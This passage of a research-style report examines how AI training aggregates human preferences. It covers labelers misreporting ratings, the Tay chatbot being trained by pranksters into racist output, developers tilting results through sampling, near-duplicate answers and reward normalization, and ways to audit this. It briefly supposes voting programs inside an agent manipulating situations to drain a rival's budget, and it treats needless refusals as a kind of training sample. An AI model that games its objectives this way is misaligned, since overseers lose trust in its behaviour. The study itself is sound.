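√(d/k) + k × √(d/n).

The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimation errors. To keep the second term small, the number of comparisons per labeler has to grow faster than the square of the number of labelers. With 100 labelers and ten features, k²d is already 100,000.

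The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the mean in a large group. Suppose 60 percent of people like a feature with a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent dislike it with a weight of 1. The median is 0.1, but the mean is −0.34. The method would provide as much of the feature as possible, and adding more people in the same proportions wouldn't bring the median closer to the mean.

### Trusting accurate raters more

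Another approach gives more weight to raters who prove accurate over time. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study labelers who give feedback repeatedly and may lie to gain influence. They report that the average loss per round shrinks to zero under their truthful method, but not under simple averaging or the median. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) applies the same idea to crowd workers who may misreport for influence or pay, and extends it to cases where the platform can't collect feedback from many workers at once.

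These methods need a benchmark to measure accuracy against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preferences usually have no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. If the benchmark reflects the majority's taste, a weighting scheme can mistake an honest minority for careless or dishonest raters.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check feedback from ordinary users. The platform generates two answers, one from a model known to be better than the other, and tests whether a user tends to prefer the better model's answers. This should catch people who click at random. But a strategic user could answer honestly on most topics to earn trust, then lie on the few that matter to her.

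### Groups that submit normalized rewards

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to relative utilitarianism. In its setting, groups such as departments of a company share the cost of training one model. Each group submits its size and a reward model. The rewards can't be negative, and either the highest must equal 1 or they must add up to 1.

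Neither formula sets the lowest reward to 0. A group that values three answers at 1, 0.7 and 0.4 can therefore gain by reporting the last as 0, which makes the trained model less likely to give that answer. When rewards must add up to 1, the group also raises the reward it reports for its favourite. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can always gain from a lie of this kind if its lowest reward is above zero and its rewards aren't all equal.

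Range normalization would block this lie but wouldn't remove the incentive to lie. A second theorem covers groups whose lowest reward is already 0. For a broad class of training penalties, it gives a condition under which honesty isn't optimal, and Sun and colleagues argue that the condition will usually hold.

We can see why by supposing that Ana's utilities for answers A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben's are 0.2, 1 and 0, and the original model gives the three answers equally often. Under a standard penalty, training makes an answer's probability proportional to e^(total reward/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.5 here. If Ana raises her report for B, B takes probability from A and C without changing the ratio between them. When the model doesn't answer B, it answers A 92 percent of the time, which gives Ana an average utility of 0.92, compared with 0.6 from B. She therefore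 wants B's probability as low as possible, so she reports her utility for B as 0.

Sun and colleagues propose charging each group for the loss it imposes on the others, using a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. The provider adds up the other groups' expected rewards and subtracts the training penalty, first for the model it would have trained without the group and then for the actual model. The group pays the first total minus the second. Its reward minus its payment then equals the true value of the training objective minus an amount it can't influence, so it does best to let the provider maximize that objective.

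| Ana's report | Chance of A, B, C | Ana's expected reward | Payment | Reward minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 30%, 67%, 3% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 57%, 38%, 5% | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The payment is in the same units as the normalized reward, so this calculation assumes that getting the best answer instead of the worst is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If it is worth more than about twice that amount to Ana, she again benefits from lying. She could also tell the provider that she has more at stake by claiming to represent a larger group.

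Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, a group that cared about harmlessness shared a model with a group that cared about humour. In the other, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries of high general quality. The ratio of the groups' sizes was 3 to 7, 5 to 5 or 7 to 3. A group could lie by overstating its size or by exaggerating the difference between its rewards and the other group's. Both lies could increase the group's expected reward, but after the payment, honesty was best in every case.

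The tests used existing reward models to represent the groups' preferences, with no human participants, and the researchers chose the final model from a set of blends instead of training a new one for each report. Calculating exact payments would also be expensive, since the provider has to train an additional model for each group, leaving that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest either comparing against versions saved during training, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the additional training early, which preserves the guarantee but can make some payments negative.

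### Preferences inferred from behaviour

A system can also infer preferences from what people do, but people can change their behaviour too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and tries to maximize their total utility. A common learning method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of what it saw.

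Suppose a thermostat learns in this way from Ana, who wants 20 degrees, and Ben, who wants 24. If both set their preferred temperature, the thermostat chooses 22. If Ana sets 16 instead, it chooses 20. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading behaviour even in more complicated cases, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against manipulation.

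But Ana may have to sit in a cold room while she misleads the thermostat. Fickinger and colleagues use this kind of discomfort to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. If people care more than M times as much about the direct results of their own actions as about what the robot does later, they always do best to act honestly. By acting against their preferences, they would directly lose at least one unit of reward, which outweighs anything the robot could provide.

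A smaller penalty for lying also reduces manipulation. Suppose three people hold a plurality vote over three options. The other two voters back different options, and Ana's favorite is the remaining one. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, but if she votes for her second choice, it wins. When each person's utilities add up to 1, she gains by lying if her second choice is worth more than a third to her, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If she also receives the option she votes for, as well as the group's choice, that share falls to a ninth.

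Clicking on a song or muting a video is a much smaller sacrifice than living in a cold room. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people first used a music recommender as they normally would. In a second session, the researchers randomly showed them one of three descriptions of how the system learned their tastes, and participants behaved differently depending on the description. In an accompanying survey, some people admitted to using private browsing or several accounts to control their recommendations, while many others said they had no wish to manipulate them. The experiment shows that people respond to how a system learns, but not that they try to outweigh other users, since each person was shaping her own recommendations.

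### People who know they are training an AI

Experiments with shared consequences show that people have mixed motives. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and stakes of $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from their university, WashU.

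People who believed their decisions would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing this after the researchers told them the training had ended. A system that learned from their choices could therefore overestimate how much people normally insist on fairness. But these participants gave up money to promote fairness, whereas the liars in the theoretical models only want a better outcome for themselves.

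Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions counted in training an algorithm. When each person's decisions counted less, people chose more selfishly, and the algorithm favoured selfish decisions. The researchers attribute this to diffused responsibility, because different incentives couldn't explain the change in behaviour. Training data for a large system may therefore be biased even though no one has much to gain by manipulating it. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* reports a related experiment in which telling people that their choices would affect future participants did not always change their behaviour.

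None of these experiments asked people to rate a language model's answers and paid them according to what the model learned. Such a test would need to give participants known, conflicting interests and vary what they knew about the other ratings. Existing rating data can't replace it, because strange ratings can have causes other than manipulation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a settled opinion, or interpret the same question differently. In two data sets, they found that inconsistent ratings were biased in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

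### Deployed systems

The best-known public case of users manipulating a language system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the tweets people sent it, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues note that the pranksters sent extreme messages and also sent them in very large numbers. Limiting each message's influence would have addressed only the extremeness of the messages. Pooled comparisons have a similar weakness, because someone who submits a hundred comparisons contributes a hundred times as many labels as someone who submits one.

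*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators have a reason to act strategically once they understand how a system combines their answers. A contracted rater may not know how the system does this or care much about the finished model, while an organized group of users might both know and care. We can't infer from incentives alone how often either kind of rater lies.

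None of this research identifies a developer that normalizes each user's utilities and adds them up to train a deployed model. The evidence that users could gain by lying to such a system comes only from theoretical models and simulations.

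## Can developers tilt an AI system's aggregation through scaling and sampling?

A developer who trains a language model on human ratings also decides what the raters see. The developer picks the questions, the model usually writes the answers, and a sampling program chooses which answers to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the comparisons depend jointly on the prompts, the model and the method of collecting ratings. Whether or not the developer thinks of them this way, these choices set the menu of options that raters compare.

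### Pooled ratings put everyone on a percentile scale

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although this harms low-income students far more than it benefits the others.

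They also prove the Borda result mentioned earlier, that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the scores from pooled training rank answers by average win rate. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive the condition behind this result:

actual average win rate = predicted average win rate + λ × score,

where λ sets a penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. The right-hand side rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score.

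An answer's win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose 80 percent of the customers have high incomes, and the chatbot can talk about essays, the grant or student loans. High-income customers prefer essays to the grant and the grant to loans. Low-income customers prefer the grant to loans and loans to essays. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the other answers, assuming raters always choose the answer they prefer and pick at random between two loan answers.

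| Loan answers on the menu | Essays | Grant | Each loan answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | – |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 84% | 34% |

With four loan answers, the grant gets the top score, although 80 percent of customers still prefer essays to the grant. (Essays would also beat loans by 80 to 20. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.)

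Siththaranjan and colleagues give another formula for the win rate that explains this reversal. In effect, pooling replaces each rater's utility for an answer with its percentile, the share of the menu that she likes less. This is itself a normalization and, as always under the Borda count, a rater's weight on a pair depends on how many answers lie between the two. Low-income customers put the grant first and essays last, so their weight on that pair is always 1. High-income customers put each new loan answer below both, so their weight on essays over the grant falls from 1 to 0.2.

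The menu doesn't always matter this much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average utility if raters' departures from that average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Adding answers then can't reverse the order of the others. The risk comes from groups that disagree systematically, as the customers do about the grant.

Better statistics can't remove the problem either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which answer has the highest average utility, because a rater who picks the grant doesn't show how much she needs it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons yield a score shaped by the sampling scheme, the assumed model of choice and the loss function, not a neutral "human preference".

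### Near-duplicate answers

Developers can add copies by accident, because a language model often words the same answer in several ways. Procaccia and colleagues define approximate clones as answers that are close under some distance measure and that every rater values almost equally, such as two texts that differ by one synonym. They prove that adding one can substantially change the scores under the standard method.

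Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of its corners:

| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after adding a near-copy |
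|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of its weight from the answer it resembles, and the other two lose little.

For any tolerance, however small, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the scores by less than that tolerance. This guarantee requires that similar answers have similar value to every rater, and that the data contain every pair of answers and match the population's true win rates. It doesn't give a general figure for how close the new answer must be.

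Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added clones. With the new weights, adding clones hardly changed the average scores. The test used one prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common clones are in real training data.

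If the four loan answers are near-copies and the three topics take up equal shares of the space, the weights would also stop those answers from deciding the result. But this depends on how someone defines the space. If loan answers fill more than 60 percent of it, the grant beats essays even if the data contains only one loan answer. Procaccia and colleagues tried several definitions of the space in the Paris test and got similar results, which is reassuring for that case.

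### Scaling each reward by its spread

Sampling also matters after the developer has a reward model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the language model writes several answers to the same question and each answer receives a reward. GRPO computes a score for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

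Many developers combine several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for length. If they add the rewards before normalizing, a reward with a wider numerical spread has more influence. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that one reward outweighed another roughly tenfold for this reason. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately over the sampled answers and then adds the results. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed separate normalization, which makes the outcome independent of each reward's units.

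This is variance normalization, with rewards in place of people and the sampled answers as the menu. The comparison with a menu is an inference from the formula, and Liu and colleagues don't make it. Suppose one reward measures helpfulness and another harmlessness. Answer A scores 8 and 6, and answer B scores 5 and 9, so both total 14 before normalization. The table shows their normalized totals with different third answers in the group.

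| Third sampled answer | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous advice | 5, 0 | 1.68 | 0.36 |
| Needless refusal | 0, 9 | −0.30 | 0.91 |

If the model writes dangerous advice, training favours A, the less harmless of the other two answers, because the dangerous answer stretches the harmlessness scale as option D stretched Mia's. A needless refusal stretches the helpfulness scale instead. One odd sample has little effect on a long training run, but if the model or the prompts consistently tend to produce one kind of bad answer, the effect would not average out.

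*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) gives a related warning that dividing each reward by its own spread changes the reward's effective weight and can change the ranking of the model's attempts. Its method adds the rewards before dividing and, at one stage of training, sets a minimum for the divisor.

Dividing by the spread also hides how large the differences were. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 end up about the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two sampled answers, only the sign of the difference remains. Each reward in Liu and colleagues' method then counts as one vote of fixed size, as each person's preference does under relative utilitarianism with two options. A reward on which all the answers tie has no influence.

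*Learning When to Think* (2026) reports that when every answer in a group was correct, a slight penalty for length produced tiny differences, which the division inflated until brevity counted as much as correctness did in other groups. The researchers stopped dividing, but this doesn't always work. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from ordinary GRPO in a test with two rewards, the model never learned the required output format. It followed the format 76 percent of the time with ordinary GRPO and 81 percent with their own method.

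Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, dividing by it amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The same small gain in accuracy then counts about five times as much on a question the model gets right 99 percent of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

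A developer's stated weights may therefore be a poor guide to the actual balance. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematical problems within a length limit, and kept the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to hard problems exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. When they rewarded short answers only if they were also correct, changing the weights had more predictable effects.

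### Agents that weigh moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests variance normalization on simulated agents that divide their confidence between two moral theories. In the simulation, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can redirect it towards one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

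They then gave the agent a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Although neither theory ever favours this action, adding it made the agent switch from redirecting the trolley to leaving it alone in many cases.

In a simplified version with a single decision, X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. When ten people are in danger, the agent redirects the trolley if its confidence in the utilitarian theory is above about 37 percent. Adding the doomsday action to the menu raises this threshold to about 78 percent. One could delete an action that both theories reject, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases.

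They also tried a system called Nash voting, in which a separate program represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. The doomsday action did not affect it. But these programs vote strategically, and apart from small irregularities in training, the system never chose a compromise that neither theory ranked first. It sometimes did compromise when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face. Variance voting chose the compromise in both cases, because it takes each theory's preferences as given.

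An agent's actions also affect which options it will face later. Ecoffet and Lehman raise, but did not test, the possibility that a program could create high-stakes situations for its rival to make the rival use up its budget.

The list of theories can matter as much as the list of actions. Suppose the agent has 60 percent confidence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in deontology, each theory's budget equals the agent's confidence in it, and the cost of votes is quadratic. Utilitarianism wins by √0.6 to √0.4 votes, or 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20 percent each, the two versions cast 0.89 votes together and win, even though they agree completely about this decision. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by the agent's confidence in it.

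### Choices that come before the ratings

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI system to discover. Designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum insists that designers must make these decisions at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out".

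In the college chatbot example, each decision can change the result, even when the menu contains only essays and the grant. If the company polls its customers, essays win by 80 to 20, but if it polls equal numbers of high- and low-income students, the two answers tie. The company could also measure how much the answers matter to each customer. Suppose hearing about the grant instead of essays is 10 units better for each low-income customer and 1 unit worse for each of the others. Among 100 customers, the grant then wins by 200 to 80. But if the company range-normalizes those numbers before adding them, every customer has a weight of 1 and essays win again.

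Developers may make such decisions without noticing. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views implicitly or indirectly.

### Effects, intentions and audits

The theorems show that sampling and scaling can change a result, and the experiments show this in small or simulated settings. Neither shows that a developer has chosen samples or scales to favour a point of view. Liu and colleagues normalize rewards to improve training, and their rewards measure things like correctness and length, not the wishes of different groups.

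Deliberate tilting isn't always wrong. The company might poll extra low-income students because its customers are unrepresentative. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum proposes using ethics to separate good manipulations from bad, and governance to promote the good and counter the bad.

An audit can measure a tilt without establishing its cause. An auditor could repeat the Paris test on a developer's own data, adding or removing near-copies and checking whether the top answers change. The auditor could also count violations of simple voting principles, such as the rule that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should not score lower. A violation would show that something is wrong with the aggregation, but not that anyone intended it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a training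 method that violates two such principles less often than the standard method does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to find out where raters disagree. Their models estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They then calculate how much of the variation comes from differences between answers rather than hidden differences between raters or instructions. A low share suggests that the choice of comparisons could matter. They tried this on a public set of human ratings in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With one version of the method, the share was 89 percent for the helpfulness ratings, 77 percent for harmlessness and 53 percent for both together.

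Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the same data and gave them pairs of answers to prompts designed to extract harmful content. The model trained on harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer 4 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the model trained on helpfulness ratings and 25 percent for the model trained on both kinds of ratings.

If a developer scales rewards by their spread and records the separate rewards for every answer sampled in training, an auditor could recalculate the totals without one kind of answer, such as needless refusals, and see which of the remaining answers change rank. This takes much less computation than retraining the model, but it doesn't show how the model's later answers would have changed.

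Evidence of intent would have to come from other records. A developer that fixed its prompts, sampling plan and scaling before seeing any ratings had less opportunity to pick a result. If a developer tried several sampling plans and kept one, an auditor would want to see the discarded runs and the reasons the developer gave at the time for its choice.
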